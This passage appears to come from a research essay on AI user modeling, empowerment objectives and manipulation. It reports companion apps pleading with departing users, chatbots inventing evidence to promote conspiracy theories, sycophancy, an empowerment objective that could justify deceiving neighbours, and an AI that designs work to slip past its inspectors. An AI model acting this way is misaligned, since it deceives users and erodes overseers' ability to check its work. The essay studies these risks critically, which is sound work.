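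Du and colleagues also had 20 people land a simulated spacecraft with an AI copilot. Calculating empowerment was too slow for this, so they rewarded the copilot for how widely the craft's final position could vary. People landed successfully 33 percent of the time with this copilot and 17 percent with one that lacked the extra reward. But both copilots also earned a reward for landing at the right site. Neither copilot was given the site's location, but both received the player's last 20 inputs, and Du and colleagues describe this kind of training as an implicit attempt to infer the goal from such inputs. When they gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot hovered, which kept many final positions possible, even though the player wanted to land.

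### Using what people actually do

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, drop the maximum and measure the information that a person's actions carry given how they really behave. They call this effective empowerment. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) calls the original quantity potential empowerment. Someone who could enter any of eight rooms but only ever uses two of them, equally often, has 3 bits of potential empowerment and 1 bit of effective empowerment. The assistant maximizes

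E[ Σ γ^*t* I(*a*ₜ ; *s*⁺ | *s*ₜ) ]

where *a*ₜ is the person's action at step *t*, *s*⁺ is a later state, I is the information the first carries about the second, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later steps less weight. To estimate this, the method repeats four steps:

1. It records situations, the actions of the person and the assistant, and what happened later.
2. A neural network learns to pick out which later state followed from a given situation and pair of actions.
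3. Another network learns to do the same without seeing the person's action.
4. The assistant earns a reward equal to the difference between the two networks' scores.

If the person's move makes a later state four times as likely as it would otherwise be, the difference is 2 bits. The assistant learns to create situations in which the person's moves make a large difference.

Myers and colleagues prove that high effective empowerment guarantees a minimum average reward over a long enough horizon. The average is over people whose wants are spread evenly across all possible states, and the proof assumes that every state is reachable. The guarantee therefore gives little assurance about one person with particular wants.

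On the easiest version of the block grid, with two blocks, the method eventually did about as well as AvE. On harder versions it did much better, while AvE did worse than a robot that moved at random. The team also tried Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen, with a program that imitates human players as the partner. These are the average scores:

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | AvE | Random moves |
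|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

Reward inference did no better than random moves in two kitchens and much worse in the third. These results show that effective empowerment can be useful but are weak evidence that it beats a competent attempt to infer what the cook wants. In one kitchen, the assistant learned to wait until its partner put an onion in an empty pot and then add a second, even though a different pot was nearly full.

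### Finishing the predictable part of a program

Much of the same team extended the idea to language models in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025). Coding assistants often write a long block of code that starts well, but then they make a decision the programmer would have made differently. The researchers wanted an assistant that would write the routine part and stop where the programmer had a real choice.

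The Empower method takes finished programs and cuts each one at a random point. A language model then estimates how predictable the next stretch of text is, and the assistant learns to write the longest stretch whose total probability stays above a threshold. The reasoning is that a word can't carry more information about the future than it contains, so predictable words give the programmer little influence over what follows, and the assistant can type them instead. Unpredictable words don't always give the programmer much influence either, since a variable's name can be hard to predict and still make no difference to what the program does.

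On 554 programming problems, a small Llama model trained this way helped a simulated programmer solve 17.6 percent, compared with 7.0 percent for the best alternative. In a test with 18 people, 78 percent said they would enjoy using the assistant more than a competing one. They accepted 8.1 percent of its suggestions and 6.2 percent of the other's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted from it. It also interrupted them less, making about 208 suggestions per person instead of 333.

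The study compared the assistant with an untrained model whose suggestions were capped in length, so some of the benefit may have come simply from training on programs. The reported results also don't show whether people solved more problems. Still, the study showed no sign of the large loss of usefulness that Christiano predicted for AIs that can't model minds. People liked an assistant that left the decisions to them, at least for completing code in programming puzzles.

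### Is there still a model of the person?

The robot in Du and colleagues' grid comes closest to having no user model, because it assumes only that the person can step into any free neighboring square. The later methods need more of a user model. Myers and colleagues' assistant has to observe the person's actions, and it learns features that encode "which states the human may want to reach". If a cook keeps walking to the wrong counter, its predictions will reflect that habit. Ellis and colleagues prompt their coding assistant to "try to infer what the human wants" the next piece of code to be.

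These are still shallow user models, because they rest on observed behavior and don't explicitly represent beliefs or feelings. They support the premise that a shallow model is enough for some useful help, but they are weaker evidence against the same-skill version of the inseparability claim. A language model that completes code has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and training it to stop at decision points doesn't remove whatever ability it has to work out what people think.

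Methods that use less information about the person can also fail badly. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a robot that must choose between two control panels for a person. The first has seven switches that affect nothing the person cares about, and the second lets the person reach any of four goals. With the first panel, the person can flip one switch or do nothing at each of three steps. That gives eight options (3 bits) per step, or 9 bits of potential empowerment in total. The second panel allows 13 distinguishable histories, or about 3.7 bits, so a robot that maximizes potential empowerment will choose the useless first panel.

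Effective empowerment gets this case right. A person who cares only about the four goals never touches the switches, so their actions carry no information when they use the first panel and 2 bits when they use the second. But the improvement comes from knowing how the person behaves, so the assistant that helps more has the more detailed user model.

Even effective empowerment can stay just as high when a person no longer gets what they want. Suppose somebody rewires the useful panel so that every control brings about the wrong goal. If the person keeps pressing the same buttons, their actions carry as much information as before. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a similar result for the information that outcomes reveal about a person's goal. In their example, this information is 0.9 bits both when people succeed 90 percent of the time and when they always fail. A system can tell these cases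 apart only if it has some information about which outcome goes with which goal.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) measures a person's power by how reliably they could attain each of many possible goals. The robot doesn't guess which goal the person has, but it needs a model of how people would act if they had each goal, including the mistakes they would make.

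That model lets the robot help in ways that ordinary empowerment would not. A robot that maximizes potential empowerment would offer as many options as possible and have no reason to ask "Are you sure?" Heitzig and Potham's robot would offer about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, where β is how reliably the person picks what they want and ζ is how strongly the robot favors sure outcomes. At their suggested ζ of 2, that is about 6 options for someone with a β of 2 and about 19 for someone with a β of 3. In another of their examples, the robot asks for confirmation once if people give the wrong order 10 percent of the time.

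A seller who wanted to hide a bad contract in a long menu could also use β. Heitzig and Potham expect to need only statistical data about people's goals. A designer could likewise use an average β for everyone, but the robot would then offer too many options to the people who are most easily overwhelmed.

### Would the objective penalize manipulation?

In the grid and kitchen experiments, the assistant could affect the person only by moving objects, so the results could not show whether it would manipulate anyone. A simple calculation suggests what the objective would reward if the assistant could talk.

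Suppose a shopper is equally likely to choose any of eight phone plans. An assistant then frightens them into choosing the most expensive plan 90 percent of the time, with the other seven equally likely. Their potential empowerment stays at 3 bits because they could still choose any plan, so this measure doesn't penalize the manipulation. Effective empowerment does penalize it, falling from 3 bits to about 0.75 because the shopper's choice has become predictable. But an honest adviser could cause the same fall by showing the shopper that one plan is much cheaper for them, so an objective based on effective empowerment also discourages steering people with good reasons.

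A developer worried about manipulation might accept that, since the assistant would have little reason to talk anyone into a single choice, but it might have a reason to talk people out of settled choices. Someone who happily renews the same plan every year has no effective empowerment in that decision, and an assistant could increase their empowerment by making them doubt themselves. Some good choices also close off others. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that has a child and can then travel to fewer places on vacation. They don't want assistants to discourage people from having children, but nothing in the objective prevents it.

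Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their robot might deceive people about one another if accurate beliefs would lead the group to a bad outcome. For example, it could tell each of two neighbors that the other has already agreed to share the cost of a fence. Because the robot would do this only when it increased people's overall power, Heitzig and Potham aren't sure it would be undesirable. They suggest discouraging it with a penalty for any gap between what people believe about others' behavior and what the robot predicts. But this safeguard against manipulation requires the robot to model people's beliefs, which is the kind of user modeling the shallow-model objection was meant to avoid.

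The objective also protects only the people it covers. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed a bystander in grids where an assistant helped a user. Depending on the conditions, the assistant reduced the bystander's effective empowerment in 27 to 96 percent of the grids. If the user were a salesperson, the customers would be bystanders, and an assistant could increase the salesperson's influence by helping to manipulate those customers.

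Myers and colleagues also warn that changing one sign in the objective produces an assistant that minimizes a person's empowerment. This resembles the small-change version of the inseparability claim, since the harmful assistant would keep everything the helpful one had learned about the person. In a kitchen or on a grid, though, it would mostly get in the person's way, which is harmful but usually isn't manipulation.

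### Advice, explanation and comfort

Empowerment works well as an objective when helping means removing an obstacle or saving effort. An assistant could fill in the name and address on a tax form and stop at the first question that requires a decision. But the user may need to know what a deduction is, and explanations fit the objective less well. Suppose eight rooms are open to someone who believes four are locked. Telling them the truth leaves their potential empowerment at 3 bits, but it could raise their effective empowerment from 2 bits to 3 if they start using the other rooms. To choose this explanation, however, the assistant must either represent what the person believes or have learned from experience how people act after hearing such things. Heitzig and Potham expect their robot to give useful information and teach skills, but they describe this as an intuition and don't prove it.

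Advice often works by narrowing someone's choices. A person who asks whether to take a job wants a reason to choose one answer, and effective empowerment may fall once they have it. A measure based on attaining goals would work better for advice, because it could rise when people make fewer mistakes, but it requires a model of those mistakes.

Comfort is the hardest kind of help to include. A grieving person who talks to a friend may feel better without being able to do anything new, so an objective that counts only rooms, blocks or lines of code gives the conversation no value. Designers could add the person's mood to the states that count, but the assistant would then have to estimate it. Even then, empowerment would measure how much the person's own actions could change their mood, so the assistant would not be rewarded just because the person felt better.

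## What deployed chatbots know about users, and how little manipulation needs

Assistants that maximize a person's empowerment have little to offer someone who wants advice or comfort. This limitation matters more if people often want those things, and the companies behind the most popular chatbots have published figures on how often they do.

### How many requests depend on feelings or personality

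OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* summarizes a 2025 study of 1.5 million conversations. In 49 percent of messages, people asked for information or advice, and in 40 percent they wanted something done, such as a draft or some code. The other 11 percent usually involved personal reflection, exploration or play. In the full study, relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9 percent of messages, less than half the share for translation.

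Anthropic found similar proportions for Claude. *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) classified 2.9 percent of about 4.5 million conversations as motivated by an emotional or psychological need, including coaching, counseling and romantic roleplay. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5 percent of all the conversations. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used a wider category, people asking what they should do in their own lives, which covered about 6 percent of 639,000 conversations.

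| Kind of use | Share |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT messages about relationships or personal reflection, 2025 | 1.9% |
| Claude conversations that began from an emotional need, 2025 | 2.9% |
| Claude conversations asking for personal guidance, 2026 | about 6% |
| ChatGPT messages that neither ask for information nor request a task, 2025 | 11% |
| ChatGPT conversations that mainly express something, volunteers in four countries, by early 2026 | about 20% |

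Even 6 percent is probably too high an estimate of the share of requests where a good answer depends on the user's feelings or personality. More than half of the conversations in that 6 percent concerned health or careers and another 11 percent concerned money, and good advice on these topics often depends more on the person's circumstances. Relationships accounted for 12 percent of them, or about 0.7 percent of all the conversations.

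The last row of the table seems to show something different. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) studied 202,590 conversations from the volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan whose health questions we discussed earlier. Over three years, the share in which people mainly expressed emotions, statements or reflections rose from a few percent to about a fifth. The volunteers do paid online work, and the category differs from OpenAI's, so the two figures aren't comparable. But the rise seems real, because among 449 people with long histories, the share was 13.7 percentage points higher in their last three active months than in their first three.

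One of the two researchers then read 400 of these conversations in full. Nearly all contained a request rather than only expressing emotion, and the details the person had disclosed made a specific answer possible. For instance, a Nigerian user asked what to do after paying a large sum to an online seller who then stopped replying. The user was presumably upset, but a useful answer depends on how they paid and what the seller promised.

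A reasonable estimate from this evidence is that 2 to 6 percent of requests to general-purpose chatbots depend on the user's feelings or personality, perhaps more among people who have used one for a year or two. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), a study of donated ChatGPT histories, also found that people mostly treat it as an adviser or assistant but increasingly as a companion. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), which presents the company's latest country data, gives no figure for emotional use but shows that asking for information is still the largest category outside work.

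The estimate supports the first premise of the shallow-model objection, that most help needs only a rough user model, but it has two weaknesses. First, the counts classify conversations by subject, but knowing the user might improve an answer on any subject. Someone who dreads the tax office and asks what a deduction is would count as asking for information, even if the best answer is a reassuring one. Second, the counts give a question about leaving a husband the same weight as one about roasting a chicken.

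### Agreeing with people takes less knowledge than helping them

Anthropic also measured how often Claude was sycophantic when people asked for guidance. An automated grader found sycophancy in 9 percent of these conversations overall, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality. The rate was 18 percent when the user had objected to something Claude said and 9 percent when they had not.

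A system can give in to an objection knowing only that the user has objected. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked whether their text messages were anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer back and forth when the user disagreed. The newer Claude Opus 4.7 replied that the messages weren't clingy, but that the user had been describing anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. Opus 4.7's better answer drew on more of what the user had revealed about their own mind.

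This is the opposite of what we would expect from the shallow-model objection, since the unhelpful behavior required the cruder user model. However, Anthropic chose the example, and sycophancy is not always manipulation. Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6, in a test on relationship conversations. Anthropic had trained Opus 4.7 on invented conversations in which users pushed back, but so much else changed between the two models that the company can't say how much this training contributed.

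### What ChatGPT remembers without being asked

A company might decide that its chatbot needs only a shallow user model and still end up with a detailed one. ChatGPT's memory feature saves short notes about a user for later conversations. Users can tell it to remember something, but it can also save whatever might be useful.

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined the memories ChatGPT had saved about real people. The 80 participants, regular users mostly in Europe and the United States, requested their ChatGPT histories under European data protection law and donated them to the study. ChatGPT had saved at least one memory for 65 of them, and 2,050 memories in all.

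The researchers searched the message before each memory for words such as "remember", "save" and "note that", and found them in 84 cases, or 4 percent. They concluded that ChatGPT had created the other 96 percent without being asked. A keyword search will miss some requests, but probably too few to change the conclusion. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) examined 7,051 memory updates and found that the system had made 95.36 percent of them without a direct command.

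GPT-4o then classified 52 percent of the memories as containing psychological information. Two of the researchers labeled a sample and agreed with GPT-4o 93 percent of the time on average. One memory recorded that a user feared failure, particularly in major career decisions. Another recorded that someone sometimes felt lonely despite having friends and family.

Those examples are more intimate than most. Desires appeared in 73 percent of the psychological memories (about 38 percent of all memories), but the researchers define desires broadly enough to include preferences and goals. Only 14 percent of the psychological memories (about 7 percent of all memories) contained an emotion. A note that somebody wants to learn Italian would count as psychological, but would be of little use to someone trying to swindle them.

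ChatGPT usually didn't have to infer what it saved, either. When GPT-4o compared each memory with the user's full history, it classified 77 percent as repeating or paraphrasing what the person had said, 14 percent as logical inferences, and 9 percent as weakly supported or unsupported. Some of that 9 percent may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o didn't have access to. The inferences could be modest. When one user asked for cheap meals that would give them more energy, ChatGPT noted that they wanted to improve their energy levels by changing their diet.

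So the user model became detailed mainly because people talk about themselves and the system keeps what they say. A rule against inferring traits would leave most of these memories in place, while a rule against storing anything psychological would remove about half, including many harmless preferences that make answers more useful. A narrower rule is hard to enforce. According to OpenAI's documentation, ChatGPT is trained not to save sensitive information unless the user asks, yet it had saved something about the health of 35 percent of participants.

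Deleting the memories would not make the system's knowledge shallow either if the conversations remained. Dash and colleagues gave three smaller models at most about 87 examples, from five people, of how ChatGPT had turned messages into memories. The models could then write roughly similar memories for other users, so anyone with the transcripts can rebuild something like the profile.

As a remedy, the researchers propose rewording the question before it reaches ChatGPT. "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" More than 94 percent of the reworded questions no longer tied the sensitive fact to the user. The researchers measured whether each question kept its meaning, but not whether the answer was as good. The answer about cannabis might be, but an adviser would need the personal facts to avoid harming the girl recovering from anorexia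 who asked how to lose weight.

### "Before you go"

ChatGPT's memories show that a chatbot can learn a lot about a user. Companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, show that a chatbot can work against what a user wants while knowing little about them.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested what six of the most downloaded companion apps do when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four messages with a companion and then sending a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now." The researchers did this 200 times with each app, using a new account or a fresh conversation each time so that the app could not use anything it had learned before.

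In five of the apps, 37.4 percent of the replies to a goodbye included an attempt to keep the user from leaving. The share was 59 percent for PolyBuzz, 57 percent for Talkie, 31 percent for Replika, 26.5 percent for Character.ai and 13.5 percent for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, had no such replies. In some replies, the companion complained that the user was leaving too soon or would hurt it by going. In others, it hinted at something the user would miss, pressed for an answer, ignored the goodbye or described physically holding the user back.

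To test whether such replies work, the researchers had 1,161 adults talk for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, built on GPT-4, and then say goodbye. Jessie gave one of six randomly chosen replies. Participants could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply | Average time before leaving | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
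| Wants to say one more thing first | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Grabs the user by the arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Complains that the user hasn't answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

Time spent chatting rose about sixfold at most, and the paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 14 times, refers to a different measure. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. The promise of one more thing made them curious, while several of the other replies made them angry enough to answer back. Among 250 people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, about 75 percent said again that they wanted to leave, and 43 percent were polite about it; one offered to come back after eight that evening.

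The companion only has to know that the user is about to leave. De Freitas and colleagues detected goodbyes in real conversations with a list of 60 expressions, such as "gtg" and "ttyl", and an app could do the same. Everyone in the same group got the same sentence, whatever they had told Jessie in the previous 15 minutes. The sentence worked because most people want to hear the end of something once someone has started it.

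A further experiment with 1,160 people compared those who had chatted for 5 minutes with those who had chatted for 15. The promise of one more thing was equally effective at keeping both groups in the chat, so ten extra minutes of rapport made no difference. The experiment did not test whether knowing the user better helps a manipulator, because Jessie had no chance to use what it had learned. A companion that remembered a user's loneliness and mentioned it at the right moment might do better than one with a stock phrase.

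Not all of these replies are manipulation on the working definition, which requires covert influence. The reply that describes grabbing the user by the arm is overt, and many people in the experiment objected to it. The curiosity reply fits the definition better. It kept people in the conversation longer than any other reply, and almost nobody reacted badly to it at the time. In a separate survey, people who read it in a sample chat rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but they were no more inclined to stop using the app or warn others about it.

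We don't know whether anyone at these companies wrote the replies deliberately. They might come from the characters the chatbots play, or from training that rewards long conversations, much as training on user ratings taught a model to encourage addiction. The companies do have a motive, because they earn more from subscriptions, purchases and advertising when users stay longer. Flourish is a public benefit corporation devoted to wellness and sold no premium extras at the time. Six apps are too few to prove that business models explain the difference, and Chai, which carried advertising, had a lower rate than Replika, which didn't. It is less likely that some apps knew their users better, since each had seen only four short messages and a goodbye.

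### Persuasion with the answers supplied

A goodbye is easy to exploit, but changing someone's mind about a decision may take more knowledge. In *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) introduced MindGames, the persuasion game described at the beginning, and tested several language models on it, including OpenAI's o1-preview.

When o1-preview was given the target bot's knowledge and values, it won 78 percent of games, far more than human persuaders did. When it had to discover them, it did not do significantly better than chance and did worse than people. The language models' questions covered all the information they needed in at most 23 percent of games, compared with about 40 percent for people.

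o1-preview did well without inferring anything, but in the games it won, the researchers had given it a complete model of its target. These results therefore don't show that manipulation needs no user model. Against a target that responds only to relevant facts, the persuader needed detailed knowledge of the target, which is the shallow-model objection's claim about manipulation. But a system can get that knowledge without any skill at reading people if somebody else has written it down. The panel showing o1-preview what the target knew and wanted resembles a page of ChatGPT's memories, more than a third of which record something the user wants.

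In the 2026 follow-up, however, o3 could persuade people without being told what they knew and wanted, although it had failed with the bot under those conditions. So the persuader needed a detailed user model largely because the bot was perfectly rational, and a persuader that talks well can persuade people without one.

Manipulation can also work without conversation. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* tested whether models could give simulated characters particular beliefs by moving objects and sending the characters in and out of rooms. To mislead a hotel guest about where a clock is, a model could let the guest see it in the cupboard, send the guest out and then move the clock. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80 percent of tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants, who made one attempt at each task.

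The model has to track what each character has seen and therefore believes. This is mental-state modeling, but a very limited kind, because the characters have no fears, habits or tastes and do nothing except watch. An assistant that chooses which emails or search results to show somebody has a similar power over what that person believes, and a record of what they have already read could be enough to use that power.

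### Why depth is the wrong place to draw the line

Usage data support the shallow-model objection's claim about help, but the farewell experiments count against its claim about manipulation. There are examples of both help and manipulation with shallow user models and with detailed ones.

| | Helps the user | Works against the user |
|---|---|---|
| Rough user model | Answers a question about a spreadsheet | Delays a user who has said goodbye |
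| Detailed user model | Notices that a user's anxiety, not their texts, is the problem | Wins a persuasion game by withholding the right facts |

A defender of the objection could answer that an 80-second delay is trivial and that serious manipulation still requires a detailed model. That may be true of getting someone to empty a savings account. It is less clear for habits, because a companion app can try the same trick at the end of every conversation, and De Freitas and colleagues estimate that such apps have hundreds of millions of users. No one has yet measured how months of these farewells affect a person.

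The objection therefore gives developers a good reason not to collect user data they don't need, since they can often help people without modeling them in depth. But it doesn't show that a system with a shallow user model is safe, because PolyBuzz could delete everything it stored about its users after each conversation and still keep asking them to stay.

A system with a more detailed user model can still do more damage. A companion that had noted that a user feels lonely despite having friends could use this to decide which user to plead with and what to say. Experiments with stock replies can't show whether personal data makes AI more persuasive in general. But a developer doesn't need to inspect a companion's user model to find out whether it manipulates users who are saying goodbye. De Freitas and colleagues said goodbye to each app and read the replies, and for every app the two people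 who classified them almost always agreed. This result is more hopeful than Garrabrant's argument would suggest, at least for manipulation this crude. Manipulation would be harder to detect in an assistant that left out one fact out of four.

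## One model arguing for and against conspiracy theories

According to the dual-use objection, user modeling can be misused like any other capability, and the answer is to control how people use it. Experiments on conspiracy theories test this well because researchers gave language models the same kind of information about people and told them either to correct a belief or strengthen it.

### Talking people out of a belief

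Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence they saw for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo summarized the theory in a sentence, and each person rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The model then received the person's description, evidence and rating, and tried to argue them out of the belief over three exchanges lasting about eight minutes. A control group talked to the same model about something unrelated.

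Belief fell by about 20 percent among people who argued with the model, and by 1 to 3 percent in the control group. In the first of two experiments, 27 percent of the people who argued with the model ended up below the midpoint of the belief scale, compared with 2 percent of the control group. The drop among those who argued with the model had not faded two months later. Belief fell slightly, by about 6 points, even among people who called the theory extremely important to them.

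These figures come from the original analysis, which contained errors. In June 2026, Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* warned readers of the journal *Science* that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that the public dataset contained stray rows. The corrected data that Costello, Pennycook and Rand released in September cover 2,044 people and still show a fall of about 20 percent. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the results in two experiments of their own.

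To do this, the model had to know what someone believed and why, which is a limited kind of mental-state modeling. The researchers got this information by asking. A more detailed user model might not have helped. In *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026), a model fact-checked the claims of 1,802 Republicans who believed there was fraud in the 2020 election. Arguments tailored to a person's values worked no better than arguments tailored to the information in their claims. *Just the facts* (2025), by the researchers behind the original experiments, tested eight versions of the conversation on 1,297 people. The only version that failed was the one in which the model had to persuade people without counterevidence.

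### The same model with the opposite instruction

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each person chose a theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it between 25 and 75. The researchers randomly assigned them to a model that argued either for or against the theory. Each conversation opened with the person's own description of the theory. The researchers let the model invent evidence for either side, except in the third experiment, where they told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

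| Model | Change in belief when arguing for | Change when arguing against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be truthful | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

Without the instruction to be truthful, GPT-4o was about as good at spreading conspiracy theories as at correcting them. Its ordinary safeguards made little difference, since it tried to promote the theory in 97 percent of conversations. One participant was 49 percent sure that the government spreads chemtrails to control behavior. Their certainty rose to 99 percent after GPT-4o supplied fabricated evidence, then fell to 10 percent after a second conversation corrected the false claims.

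In the first experiment, large changes in belief were more common when the model argued for the truth, which the averages don't show. Sixteen percent of people moved at least 40 points when it argued against their theory, compared with 7 percent when it argued for it. Models that made more false claims also weren't more persuasive. Claude's share of false claims was about half that of Gemini and Grok, yet it raised belief the most.

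The results support the same-facts version of the inseparability claim for this kind of conversation. Someone's reasons for half-believing in chemtrails are as useful for refuting the theory as for confirming it. People who trusted AI more also changed their beliefs more, whether the model argued for or against a theory, so an honest persuader and a dishonest one could both use trust in AI to choose whom to talk to. But the experiments didn't vary how much the model knew about each person, so they can't show how much the user model added to the harm.

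### What the honesty instruction changed

Telling GPT-4o to be truthful reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories by almost two-thirds and left its ability to correct them about the same. The researchers did this by adding a few sentences to the model's instructions, without removing anything from the user model. This is the kind of control that defenders of the dual-use objection have in mind.

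The instruction worked partly because GPT-4o made no real attempt to promote the theory in about 15 percent of the conversations in which it was supposed to. In those conversations, it often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts, and belief fell by 14 points. When it did attempt to promote the theory, it was still only 64 percent as effective as without the instruction.

GPT-4o could still persuade people a good deal with true statements. It could stress suggestive facts, leave out context, or put two true claims side by side to imply a false one. In the second experiment, where it was free to lie, the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims still raised belief by 11.5 points, close to the average. So checking each claim separately would miss much of the problem.

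An honesty rule also protects people only when the harmful conclusion is false. An automated fact-checker rated 91 percent of the participants' theories as false, so a model that stuck to the facts had little evidence to offer for them. But a companion app may be truthful when it tells a departing user that it has one more thing to tell them, and so may a salesperson who lists the real advantages of a loan to somebody who can't afford it.

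OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the fourth model in the last experiment, did better without being told to be truthful. When the researchers asked it to promote a theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5 percent of conversations and refused in another 15.6 percent. Belief fell by 14 points on average. So developers can build this behavior into a capable model, but they don't always do so, as the other three companies' models show.

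### Children who understand other minds

The conspiracy experiments tested factual argument more than insight into other people. Research on children gives more direct evidence on whether modeling other people's mental states serves both good and bad ends.

Children who understand other minds better tend to be more helpful, but they also tend to lie more. In *Theory of mind and prosocial behavior in childhood*, Imuta, Henry and colleagues (2016) combined 76 studies of 6,432 children aged 2 to 12 and found a correlation of 0.19 between theory of mind and helpfulness. In *Lying and Theory of Mind*, Lee and Imuta (2021) combined 81 studies of 7,826 children aged 2 to 14 and found a correlation of 0.23 between theory of mind and lying. Both links are weak, since squaring the correlations shows that differences in theory of mind account for only about 4 percent of the variation in helpfulness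 and 5 percent of the variation in lying.

The link with lying was strongest for keeping up a lie after telling it and weakest for lying spontaneously. The studies included both selfish lies and kind ones, such as pretending to like a present, and the link did not differ significantly between them.

An experiment by Genyue Fu, Kang Lee and colleagues suggests that understanding other minds can cause lying, which correlations alone can't show. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding Others’ Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie*, the researchers found 42 children, about three years old, who never lied in a game where they could win a candy only by lying about where it was. Some of the children were then trained in theory of mind. They learned, for instance, that another person would expect a pencil box to contain pencils even though the child had seen that it didn't.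 The others practiced reasoning about quantities. After six sessions, the children trained in theory of mind were more likely to lie in the game than the others, and the difference lasted for a month.

Some kinds of understanding may matter more than others for lying. Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2021), in *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function*, tested 97 Chinese children three times, about four months apart. Understanding that people want different things predicted whether children's lying would develop, as did knowing that someone who hasn't seen something may not know about it. Understanding that other people can hold false beliefs did not predict this. Because a helper needs both of the kinds of understanding that predicted lying, this is better evidence for the same-skill version than the correlations are, though it comes from one small study.

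Parents respond to this by teaching children not to lie, and nobody proposes to stop them from learning what other people want. The comparison supports the dual-use objection, but parents can be relaxed about such learning because a three-year-old seldom fools them for long.

### The police analyst

The police analyst example at the beginning comes from a reader of *Thoughts on Human Models*, who thought its claim about closeness sounded like magical thinking. The analyst, Taylor, wants to save detectives time by training a simple statistical model on past cases to predict which new ones they will never solve.

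Taylor should go ahead, even though a criminal could use what the program learns. If it learns that police rarely solve burglaries that go unreported for a week, a burglar could use that to target houses whose owners are on vacation. But the program can't choose a house, break in or sell the jewelry unless someone adds those abilities.

The AGI that worried Kumar and Garrabrant could make plans and carry them out. Today's chatbots fall between that AGI and Taylor's program. They can't do everything a person can, but they already talk to the people they model, and many kinds of manipulation require only talk. Taylor's program is therefore a good counterexample to the idea that any program that predicts people is dangerous, but it is weak evidence that a system that can also act on its predictions is safe.

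### When the person modeled is also the inspector

Kumar and Garrabrant answer the dual-use objection by arguing that a system's work is harder to check if the system models people. Their example is an AGI that designs the mass transit system for a new city. Its developers test it on invented cities, and its designs look sensible and come with supporting arguments. How much this should reassure the developers depends on what information the system has.

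Suppose half of its possible designs are good and inspectors always approve a good one. If the system knows only about transit, a bad design might get past them 10 percent of the time. An approved design then has a 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05), or 91 percent, chance of being good. If the system also knows what inspectors tend to overlook, a bad design might get past them 80 percent of the time, and that chance falls to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.4), or 56 percent. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how approval can become weaker evidence even when the inspectors are just as careful. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past tests instead of the material.

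Adding more inspectors helps only if they make different mistakes, rather than all falling for the same argument. Another reader of the post calculated that three safeguards that each work 60 percent of the time give 94 percent protection if they fail independently (1 − 0.4³), but only 60 percent, the same as a single safeguard, if they always fail together.

Even if the system knew nothing about people, the inspection would not be fully independent. Developers who reject designs that look bad and adjust the system until one passes are also selecting for designs that fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant accept this but think the effect is weaker, because developers make such selections less often than a system searching for designs people will approve. A critic added that any system whose work suits people must already contain some information about what they want.

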